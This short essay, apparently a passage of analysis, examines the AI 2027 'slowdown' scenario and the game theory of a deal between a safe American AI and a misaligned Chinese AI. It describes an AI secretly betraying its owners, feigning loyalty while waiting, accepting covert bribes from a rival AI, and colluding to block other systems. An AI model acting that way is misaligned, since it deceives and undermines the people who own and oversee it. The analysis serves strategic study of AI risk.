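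The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* includes a bargain between an American and a Chinese AI. The American company replaces a dangerous model that speeds up its AI research 70-fold with a safer one that speeds it up 20-fold. It loses its lead and recovers only because it has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. The Chinese company suspects that its own AI is misaligned, but can't slow down without falling further behind. When the two countries' AIs eventually negotiate, the Chinese AI, which is indeed misaligned, secretly betrays its owners and accepts a peace that favours the United States in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

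An unsafe AI's promise is not very reliable by itself, especially after the AI has betrayed its owners. The safe side may also be tempted to break the deal. If the safe side's chance of winning rises from 80% to 95% within a year, the unsafe AI could then expect only 3.5% from a war, and the safe side might decide to give it no more than that. If the unsafe AI foresees this, it may prefer to fight now.

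The deal therefore needs a way to hold both sides to its terms when their relative power changes. The two sides could replace their chips with tamper-resistant ones that run only AIs both have approved, or build a new AI together to enforce the deal. Exchanging things in small steps would also help, because neither side would lose much if the other cheated. A safe AI with a record of keeping its word would have an advantage in negotiations, though its human owners would have to honour the deal too.

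Bargaining is awkward in the test case because the leader doesn't know whether the rival's AI is loyal or unsafe. If the leader's AI secretly offers it a reward for betraying its owners, a loyal AI will report the offer, and the leader will have caused a diplomatic crisis. An unsafe one may pretend to be loyal and wait. A better first offer would be one both governments could accept openly, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits in return for inspections.

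A deal with one unsafe AI also doesn't prevent others from being built. If ten more appeared as costs fell, and each got 5% of what the safe side had left, the safe side would keep about 60% of what it started with. Both parties to the first deal would lose, so the unsafe AI would have its own reason to help stop anyone from building a third system.
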